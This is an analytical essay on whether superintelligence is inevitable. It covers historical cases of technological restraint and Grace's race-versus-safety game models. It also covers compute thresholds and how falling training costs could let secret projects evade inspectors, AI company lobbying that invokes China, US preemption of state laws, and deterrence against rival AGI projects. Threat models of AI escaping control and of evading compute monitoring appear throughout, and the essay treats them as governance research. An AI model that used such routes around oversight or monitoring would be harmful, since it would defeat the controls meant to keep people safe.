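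The examples also leave out ideas that nobody took up. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, lists longer delays in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). People wove for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have arrived decades late because early hardware and funding favoured a rival approach.

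On failed bans, Barnett and colleagues limit their own claim. "Delaying or regulating its use may be possible," they write, and they think only that we can't give up such a technology entirely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's similar "technological completion conjecture" of 2014, which Grace quotes, is that people will obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide unless scientific and technological effort more or less ceases. This may well be true of superintelligence, but it doesn't settle what a government should do in the next ten years, because delay can be valuable.

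Determinism gives no reason to automate "now". If nobody could change the date, there would be no point in hiring engineers to bring it forward. If a small start-up can bring it forward, a large government can probably delay it. The advice to hurry depends entirely on the claim that full automation is desirable, which gets two short paragraphs about cures, longer lives and an end to chronic pain. *Water Above the Ocean* objects that this part has neither evidence nor argument. Its author is not opposed to determinism, and believes that the way people produce things largely shapes their society. Growing rice, for instance, requires irrigation and somebody to organise it. One can believe this and still think that people choose whether to plant rice, and the choice matters more when a technology will do more to shape society.

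Even a nearly fixed course would leave room for choices that matter. Barnett and colleagues say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, but "roughly" is loose enough for a vaccine to arrive a year before an epidemic or a year after it. Drago thinks people can speed up protective technologies and hold back dangerous ones, an approach called differential development. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* adds that humanity is getting better at acting together, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose its path through the tech tree. Barnett and colleagues' essay projects technology far into the future but treats people's ability to cooperate as fixed.

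Developers don't always claim inevitability. Amodei traced powerful AI back to the invention of the transistor. But *When AI builds itself*, an account by his company, Anthropic, of how much of its research it now delegates to AI, says recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable", although it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

### Technologies that people held back

The strongest evidence against "soon" would be a valuable technology that people could have developed but chose not to. Grace lists about ten candidates, including vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The US drug regulator banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Borretti notes that rich countries make it very hard to build even a house. Economic value doesn't guarantee that people will go ahead, but the candidates vary widely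 in how closely they resemble superintelligence.

Nuclear power resembles it least. Substitutes explain much of the restraint, as Barnett and colleagues say, and only some countries held back. France gets most of its electricity from reactors. The restraint may also be temporary. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of the worst US nuclear accident, once its owner reopens it. But that accident happened in 1979, so "only delayed" can mean a delay of more than forty years, which people worried about superintelligence would welcome.

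Human cloning and germline editing, which changes genes that children inherit, are better examples of worldwide restraint. Grace observes that countries have barely pursued either, even though they have no explicit agreement and genetic improvement could make a country more competitive. When a scientist in China edited the genes of embryos that became babies, the authorities imprisoned him. The essay's reply about cloning, that results come too slowly to show shareholders each quarter, also applies to germline editing, since an edited child takes about twenty years to grow up. AI makes money far sooner. These cases are good evidence that moral disgust can hold back a technology across very different political systems, but weaker evidence that it could hold back one that is already earning billions.

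Biological weapons are a test case for the military side of the argument. Most countries renounced them in a 1972 treaty that has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous programme. Grace allows that such weapons may not be very useful, since an epidemic can spread back to the army that started it. That would usually be a reason to discount the example, but it makes the example relevant to people who expect superintelligence to escape control, because they think superintelligence would turn on its owner in the same way.

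Grace points out that engineers could build a machine that spreads caviar on roads, but nobody does because it would be useless. If a superintelligence would probably destroy whoever switched it on, it would be even less useful, and there would be no economic incentive to build it. The "unavoidable economic incentives" in the Mechanize essay therefore depend on what people believe about the danger, and those beliefs can change. The weakness of the comparison is that everyone agrees the caviar machine would be useless, while experts disagree about the danger of superintelligence. A single group that was confident of its safety and had enough computers could build it.

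Barnett and colleagues prefer the comparison with nuclear weapons, which no conventional weapon can match. Even there the record is mixed. According to Maas, governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, and nine countries have the bomb today. Some of those that gave up had American protection as a substitute. A bigger problem with taking comfort from this record is that stopping at nine countries, which counts as a success for nuclear arms control, would be a catastrophe with superintelligence if the first one can't be controlled.

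Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is. They are more likely to remember weapons that were built than ones that were abandoned, such as the "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union planned to make from radioactive material. They also tend to assume that abandoned projects would never have worked. Maas listed about 160 candidate cases of restraint, but said that many needed much more analysis. Some seem doubtful, such as the decline of the electric car after the 1900s. He attributes it to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries probably had a lot to do with it.

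His most serious concession is that AI differs from the projects that developers often abandoned, which had a long, uncertain path to completion and nothing to sell along the way, belonged to a single institution, or were unpopular with the public. A nuclear-powered aircraft earns nothing until it flies, whereas AI developers can sell every step towards superintelligence and use the income to pay for the next. The public may now dislike AI too, but this income still makes it different from nearly everything on his list, and it means companies are less likely to restrain themselves than to be restrained by law.

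### When somebody else will build it anyway

Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to begin it. Many people at AI companies reason the same way, although several of their leaders have since called for a slower pace. A simple game from Grace's essay suggests that this argument, though it sounds like common sense, depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is and how certain one is that others will go ahead.

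Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. So far it is always better to build. Grace then adds a chance, which we can call *p*, that any building destroys everything, at a cost of 10 units to each player. If the other player holds back, building is worth

−1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 9 − 20*p*,

while holding back is worth nothing. It therefore pays to build only if *p* is below 45 per cent. If the other player builds, someone who holds back loses 10 units whatever happens, whereas someone who builds loses 1 + 10*p*. It then pays to build unless *p* is above 90 per cent. Grace uses 50 per cent, at which each player does best by copying the other.

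She made these numbers up, and extinction is surely worse than losing a race. If it is ten times as bad, a player should build only when the risk is below about 8 per cent if the rival holds back, but at any risk up to 90 per cent if the rival builds, because holding back then doesn't remove the danger. Somebody convinced that others will go ahead has a reason to accept risks they would otherwise find insane, which is one way a belief in inevitability can help to make itself true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a quotation from the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who made the broader point that determinism has real consequences when influential people believe in it.

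The game understates the risk of building, because it assumes that a second builder adds no danger. Grace also tried a model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of each player's safety work benefits the other. In one version, unaligned AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts no effort into safety. The player still does best by putting all their effort into safety and giving up any chance of winning. Other settings favour racing, and Grace admits that her models are flawed. But they show that "they will build it anyway" doesn't by itself justify building it first.

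### A frontier with very few people on it

If the outcome depends on what competitors do, the number of competitors matters. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" Borretti asks. In his account, two companies in one city lead the field and spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. So few researchers can do this work that they keep moving between the same employers. Only the United States and China are in contention for the most advanced AI, with Europe barely a contender, whereas even North Korea managed to build a nuclear bomb.

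Two is an undercount, since Google also makes some of the strongest models, but the general picture is right, and it weakens the argument from independent invention. Borretti lists the methods that the leading companies adopted at about the same time: training on ever more text, then tuning models with human feedback, then synthetic data and reasoning models, and now reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The companies arrived at these methods together partly because their staff had worked together, whereas Hall and Héroult had never heard of each other.

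The failed bans cited in the Mechanize essay mostly concerned things that are easy to copy, such as books, designs for machines and encryption software. A finished AI model is also easy to copy, because it is a file. Making a better model than any that exists is more like enriching uranium, because it requires a huge, conspicuous facility. A government that wanted to stop superintelligence would therefore have to act before the training finished, while there are only a few places to look.

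It is less clear whether there will be only a few places in two years' time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between the best proprietary models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the day when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several important open-weight releases since 2024 had also been roughly two to six months behind at launch. The gap is wider in cyber capabilities, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

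These figures weaken the hope that American companies could stop superintelligence by themselves. If they all stopped tomorrow, Chinese developers might match their public models by the spring, or a little later if the companies' unreleased models are further ahead. But the lag was measured while the American companies were still advancing, so it doesn't show how fast Chinese developers would progress alone. Followers can learn from the leader's published methods, train on its models' answers and avoid its mistakes, and they may slow down a good deal without a leader to follow. No leading AI company has stopped for long enough to test this.

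The evidence on computing power is more awkward for Borretti. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. He also reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is lower than outsiders had generally guessed. An H100, a standard AI chip from Nvidia, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 of them for 100 days. That is still a large facility. But if better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, after three years an equally capable model would need only about 1,100 chips, which an inspector could easily miss.

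backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post from the day after Kaplan's article, calls this really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would let everybody publish advances in algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors are watching every cluster big enough to use them. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models may not include the largest. He guesses that one of these, Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that a developer with the latest methods would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. A third thought that secret projects would be easier than the authors of Plan A had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. That seems the right conclusion. Cheaper training limits how long a halt can hold, but it doesn't make a halt impossible.

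Better algorithms aren't free, either. Researchers find them by running huge numbers of experiments, and the experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If a regulator cut a company's research computing to a tenth, progress would fall to about 35 per cent of its former rate. The company would need six to seven times as much research labour to compensate, and any AI systems doing that labour would need chips too. These figures depend on assumed exponents, but if the exponents are roughly right, the companies with the most chips will also find most of the new methods. Kaplan likewise thinks computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

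Borretti's argument is therefore stronger for the next advance than for advances already made. A few companies and two governments could probably prevent a system far beyond today's, if they wanted to. They would find it much harder to keep today's abilities from everyone else, especially once a developer has published a model's files. The details of the rules would also matter. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic now recommends a threshold ten times lower. But any limit on single training runs will miss more models as methods improve, whereas a limit on research computing would also slow the improvement. Without a limit on research computing, the number of groups that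 would have to agree to stop will probably grow every year.

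## The China argument in company lobbying and US policy

Any government that proposed a limit on research computing would soon face the objection that China would not observe it. In the United States, this objection moved from essays into official policy within about a year. During that time, companies began using it to justify requests that had little to do with superintelligence.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He then founded an investment fund of the same name to bet on the AI boom he predicted. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.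 The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret, with public money and under military command. A few months later AI companies also cited China as a rival, but they wanted government help without military command.

Witnesses had already made similar arguments in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry. Leach found that witnesses used their accounts of AI's future to argue for the rules they preferred, and presented other approaches as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

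### What three companies asked for

In January 2025 President Trump signed an order that called for American "global dominance" in AI and for a plan to secure it. The White House invited comments, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replied in March.

OpenAI (2025) used the China argument the most. The company wrote on the first page that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and it cited China in support of nearly everything it asked for.

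OpenAI asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws on the security of advanced models if they joined a voluntary partnership with federal agencies. State legislators had introduced 781 AI-related bills that year. OpenAI argued that states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the cost of complying helps China. That is probably true, but how much it helps depends on the cost, which OpenAI didn't estimate. The only state measure it named was California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

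OpenAI also wanted the government to protect training on copyrighted works as fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some uses without the owner's permission. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American companies had no fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". This is a reason to give American companies the data, but not to exempt them from paying for it. Congress could, for example, require copyright owners to license their work at a set price. That price might be high enough to hold American companies back, but OpenAI gave no figures to show this either.

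On energy, OpenAI asked for new transmission lines and faster permits, possibly with a national security waiver from environmental review. It warned that hundreds of billions of dollars would otherwise flow to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party. On exports, it wanted to keep American AI from China and a few countries aligned with it, while selling more freely to most others. It called this a "commercial growth lens" and counted the whole world except China and those countries as the available market.

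Anthropic (2025) expected "powerful AI" as early as late 2026 or 2027. Its argument about China was mainly about chips. It asked the government to put export controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for sale to China under the existing limits. The H20 was weaker than Nvidia's best chips for initial training but excelled at generating text, which developers need for reinforcement learning. Buyers in some countries could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic also wanted to lower that limit because it feared that smugglers would pass the chips on to China.

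Anthropic also used a Chinese model to argue for more government oversight. It had found that DeepSeek's R1 would answer most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user's purpose was obviously malicious. The company therefore asked the government to keep the federal AI Safety Institute and build up its ability to test powerful models, including American ones.

Its largest request was for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, roughly a tenth of average US power use. It expected training a single leading model to take five gigawatts by then. On energy, it warned that American developers might move to authoritarian countries with cheap electricity. Its main requests did not include copyright or state law.

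In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asked for much the same as OpenAI: federal law in place of a "chaotic patchwork" of state laws on advanced AI, fair use of copyrighted material, and faster permits for power lines. It also opposed making developers liable for what customers do with their models. But most of its case did not depend on China being the main competitor. Google named China only once, in a complaint about mistakenly granted patents that foreign companies could use to block American companies. Elsewhere it wrote of a "global AI competition" and warned that America's lead was "not assured".

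The companies disagreed most clearly about the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to limit sales of advanced chips around the world. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) again argued for tightening it. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three tiers of countries but move more countries into the top tier and remove the caps on computing power there. Google complained of "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. Each said its preference would help keep America ahead. Google rents out computing power abroad, and Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, so each company's view of the national interest also suited its business. That doesn't make either company wrong, but the goal of beating China settles very little about which policy to choose.

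### "Winning the Race"

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its introduction compares AI to the space race and says it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win". It also says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

A contest over the size of an AI industry has no end point, unlike Aschenbrenner's race, which ends when one side gains a decisive advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe that a race needs a defined end state, which is why there is no "GDP race", and that a country that falls behind can catch up later if AI gives nobody the power to dominate the others. The urgency of the China-race claim comes from the idea of a decisive advantage, but much of what the companies asked for, such as easier permits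 and larger export markets, concerns the size of the industry.

The table compares their main requests with what the government did.

| Request | Role of China in the argument | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws (OpenAI, Google) | OpenAI: state laws burden American companies more than Chinese ones. Google: a patchwork slows American AI, with no mention of China | The plan told agencies to consider withholding funds from states with burdensome rules. Congress had passed no override by late November 2026 |
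| Protect training on copyrighted works (OpenAI, Google) | OpenAI: America loses the race without it. Google: no mention of China | The plan left copyright out, though Trump supported the companies' position in a speech |
| Speed up power and permits (all three) | OpenAI: investment would go to Chinese-backed projects. Anthropic: developers might move to authoritarian countries | The plan proposed easier environmental reviews and the use of federal land |
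| Tighten chip controls (Anthropic) | China could use the chips to train and run powerful models | The plan proposed stricter enforcement and new controls on parts for chip-making equipment |
| Loosen export rules for other countries (OpenAI, Google) | OpenAI: other countries should build on American AI and not on China's. Google: no mention of China | The Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule, and the plan promoted exports to allies |

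The companies got most of what they wanted on energy. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, includes exemptions from some environmental reviews and a complaint that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built up its grid. The comparison with China is most relevant here because a shortage of electricity can limit how much AI a country runs.

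On copyright, AI companies got encouragement but no policy. The lawyers Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues report in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* that Trump said at the plan's launch that the companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book, and added, "China's not doing it." His argument was almost the same as OpenAI's, but the speech didn't change the law.

The similarities don't show that the companies persuaded the government. Six weeks before the first of the three submissions, Trump had issued an order calling for global dominance, which OpenAI quoted at the top of its submission. The companies were partly repeating the administration's own views. Officials who already disliked regulation and wanted to build power stations needed little persuasion from OpenAI. The companies' submissions were also among 8,755 comments that the White House received, according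 to the law firm Mintz (2025).

The companies' reactions were mixed. Anthropic was pleased that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, but it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. The government had restricted H20 sales to China in April 2025, as Anthropic wanted, but agreed in July to allow them again. It would probably not have done so if it thought survival depended on beating China to superintelligence. OpenAI (2025) welcomed the plan in an October letter that also asked for more work on energy.

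### Overriding state laws

The most sweeping attempt to override state AI laws came before the plan, in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Despite these warnings, the Senate, which also had a Republican majority, voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, credits campaigners for states' rights and children's online safety, who argued that the moratorium would harm consumers.

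The action plan revived a weaker form of the idea. Officials proposed to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding federal money, which reminded the law firm Latham & Watkins of the failed moratorium. They also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but did not say who would decide which laws were prudent.

The administration then went further. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In March 2026, it reports, the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act has no force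 where it conflicts with federal regulation.

The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. OpenAI had conceded in a footnote to its 2025 submission that federal preemption "will require an act of Congress".

Even so, the threat of a lawsuit that might fail can affect what states do. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. But the lawsuits may not have been the reason for the change, since the governor had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it in 2024.

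In Congress, the proposal to override state AI laws gradually became tied to federal safety rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June 2026 draft bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have been audited twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

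Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. State laws on privacy, consumer protection and other general matters would mostly remain. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep stricter ones. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a complete override of state laws less likely, but supporters of an override have also been making their case to voters through advertising.

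Companies often treat a single national rule and a light rule as the same request, but they are separate. If the worry is that fifty sets of paperwork slow American companies down, one strict federal law would solve it. Competition with China is a reason to avoid duplication and waste. Showing that it is also a reason to avoid safety rules would require estimating how much those rules delay companies and what the United States would gain from the time saved.

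### Does deregulation make a country safer?

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, takes up that question. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In an August 2025 article, he accepts for the sake of argument that the race is real, but thinks deregulation would not deliver the lasting lead, faster innovation or greater security that its supporters promise.

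He argues that leads in AI don't last because the technology spreads too quickly. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Raschka more recently measured the best Chinese open-weight model at 93 days behind the best public American one, which also suggests a short lead.

On innovation, Abiri points out that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that environmental standards didn't destroy the car industry. He also credits those standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD, which surely overstates their role. A review he cites is better evidence, since it found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But the effect of an AI rule depends on what it requires.

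How long an American lead would survive a new rule depends on how much the rule slows American developers. Suppose that American and Chinese developers would otherwise advance at the same speed. A rule that slowed the Americans by 2 per cent and did not affect the Chinese would set the Americans back about a week a year, so a 93-day lead would last for nearly 13 years. If the rule halved their speed, the lead would be gone in about six months. Audits and incident reports are probably close to the first case, and a long pause in training is closer to the second. This calculation leaves out recursive self-improvement, which could make a small loss of speed grow. It also leaves out how much followers learn from the leader, which would make the lead last longer.

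Third, Abiri argues that deregulation creates its own dangers. He expects propaganda and cyberattacks first, then AI that helps small groups with biological weapons, and finally AGI that nobody can control. A country that removes its safeguards is exposed to these dangers whether or not it stays ahead in AI.

The best reply to Abiri starts from his own evidence that AI capabilities spread within months. If they do, American rules can only briefly keep malicious users from getting AI help with biological weapons, because a foreign model that anyone can download will soon offer the same help. Safeguards on American models would still gain some time, which governments could use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The administration's plan would require federally funded institutions to use suppliers that do this screening. So the plan is not as purely deregulatory as Abiri's term suggests, and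 some of the most useful safety rules hardly slow AI developers.

A second reply is that even a short lead could be decisive if it comes at the right moment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this argument but reject it. As in Grace's game before she adds the risk of extinction, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that nobody raced. Supporters of racing can add that a slowdown would also delay safety research, because researchers need powerful models to learn how to make them safe. On this view, Abiri may be right that a race leaves everyone less secure, but a country that drops out alone is worse off than if it had kept racing.

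Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer, much as Grace does, that the danger affects whether a country should race. Racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including AI that escapes control and a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first, and these would harm the winner too. Countries can also influence each other through agreements and threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but think such certainty implausible. Whether racing is justified therefore depends largely on whether China is racing.

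Abiri's argument is a strong answer to the claim that the United States can't risk audits, disclosure or testing, since these reduce its lead only slightly. It is less convincing as a case for slowing down a great deal without China, which requires believing either that China would slow down too or that losing control is a greater danger than coming second.

### The risk of provoking a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose an all-out race for national security reasons. Hendrycks directs the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he became head of AI at Meta. They agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage, but conclude that its rivals would try to prevent this.

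If the Chinese government believed that an American project was months away from giving the United States permanent military dominance, it would have a strong reason to stop it. It could begin with spying and cyberattacks on the computers that train the model and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think a Manhattan Project for AGI would be especially provocative, because nobody could hide data centres that large.

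They still want the United States to compete with China, for instance by making more of its own chips and adopting AI in its armed forces. They also want governments to track advanced chips and protect finished models from theft, mainly to keep both away from terrorists. But they think no country should seek sole control of superintelligence.

Their case is a serious problem for the China-race claim, because the belief that makes winning so attractive also gives the losing side a reason to attack before the race ends. Anyone who recommends racing therefore has to explain why China would let the United States win. One answer is that China might not notice in time, which is easier to believe given Kaplan's evidence that developers need less computing power than outsiders had guessed.

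Secrecy would weaken deterrence without making the world much safer. A government that can't tell how close its rival is to superintelligence may do nothing until it's too late, or it may attack a project that was never near it. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missiles and knew roughly what they would do. Nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligence, so the two governments would have to agree on what counts as a threat before a crisis began.

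## Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The claim that the United States is racing China to superintelligence is sound only if China is trying to build it first and would continue if the United States stopped. Chinese companies clearly compete with American ones, and they make the best models that anyone can download, but that doesn't establish either condition.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition helps to separate racing from ordinary competition. They say a country races to AGI if the wish to get there first is the main reason for what it does about advanced AI, so that it avoids rules that would slow it down and tries to slow its rivals. Even the United States only partly fits this definition. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the Trump administration has repeatedly loosened its export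 controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that put winning above everything else would probably have blocked those sales.

### The case that the race is an American story

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which first appeared in 2025, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion and largely agree. They see much less secrecy and control of technology than in the nuclear arms race. They also don't think China is talking or acting, at least publicly, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. In their view, some of the Americans who tell the story probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat because they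 benefit from competitive policies.

Chinese policy gives Ó hÉigeartaigh a good deal of support, because the government could meet the targets in its 2017 and 2025 AI policies without building superintelligence. The 2017 plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is probably why OpenAI used that date in its lobbying. But the plan measures success mainly by the size of the industry, with a target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI business. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is about getting people to use AI, and calls for take-up of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

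Investment in AI is also much lower in China than in the United States. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. Those figures exclude state funds and what large companies spend on their own data centres, but the gap is wide there too. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud computing and AI over three years. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta each spent more than that in 2025 alone.

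Low spending is weaker evidence about Chinese aims than it looks, however, because American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The policy documents are better evidence because a chip shortage doesn't stop a government from stating its goals. But they wouldn't reveal a secret programme like the Soviet Union's on biological weapons.

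Ó hÉigeartaigh also finds support in the writing of Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of the race. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* that argues the United States should race, Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China could become competitive "once the CCP wakes up to AGI". So he thought at the time that the Chinese Communist Party had not yet joined the race, though he expected it to do so later.

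### What Chinese companies say and build

The evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh has grown since 2025. The short lag of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that Chinese developers can stay close behind the leaders. It doesn't show what they are aiming for, since a company that only wanted to sell programming agents would build much the same model. But it does mean that if the Chinese government decided to start racing, it could do so quickly.

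Some Chinese executives also say openly that they want more than good products. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Recursive self-improvement could make a small lead decisive, whatever a company's reasons for working on it.

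jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Wu's speech suggests at least one exception. On the whole, Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely" is harder to defend in late 2026 than it was when he wrote it. The other half of his claim has held up better. None of these remarks is about using superintelligence to dominate the world, which is what American writers fear.

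Chinese companies' goals are also a poor guide to what their government will allow. In 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, which cost its owners many billions of dollars. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, argues that the AI race in China is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. A party that fears losing power has good reason to stop its companies from building something nobody can control. But it also has reason to want a superintelligence that would obey it, and to want one before the Americans do. Which policy it chooses depends largely on whether Chinese leaders think anyone can control superintelligence.

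### How people in both countries read DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as its American rivals and seemed to need far less computing power. Chuck Schumer, then the leading Democrat in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) summarises a study of what people said about DeepSeek over the following months. The study compared US government texts, the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, the American forum Reddit, and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu.

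The differences are clearest over chips. DeepSeek had trained R1 on the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. US officials concluded that the controls had gaps and needed tightening. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around them, and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet concluded that the controls had failed and that sanctions only made Chinese companies more inventive.

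Reddit users were more interested in Nvidia's share price, after the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. The most sober of the four readings was arguably on Zhihu, where engineers who were pleased with DeepSeek's success also noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

Liu and Widder found a similar pattern in discussions of scale. Both governments kept pursuing it, even though an efficient model might make huge data centres look less necessary. US officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to produce energy and build faster. Liu and Widder describe a loop in which talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of a race. They conclude that commentators do more than describe an existing race.

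The loop is real, but the conclusion goes too far. If talk of a race leads two governments to spend hundreds of billions of dollars trying to outdo each other, they are in a race, however it began. The study is better evidence about how people argue than about what the Chinese government intends. It also provides little evidence about ordinary citizens, since Reddit and Zhihu users who discuss AI chips are mostly enthusiasts.

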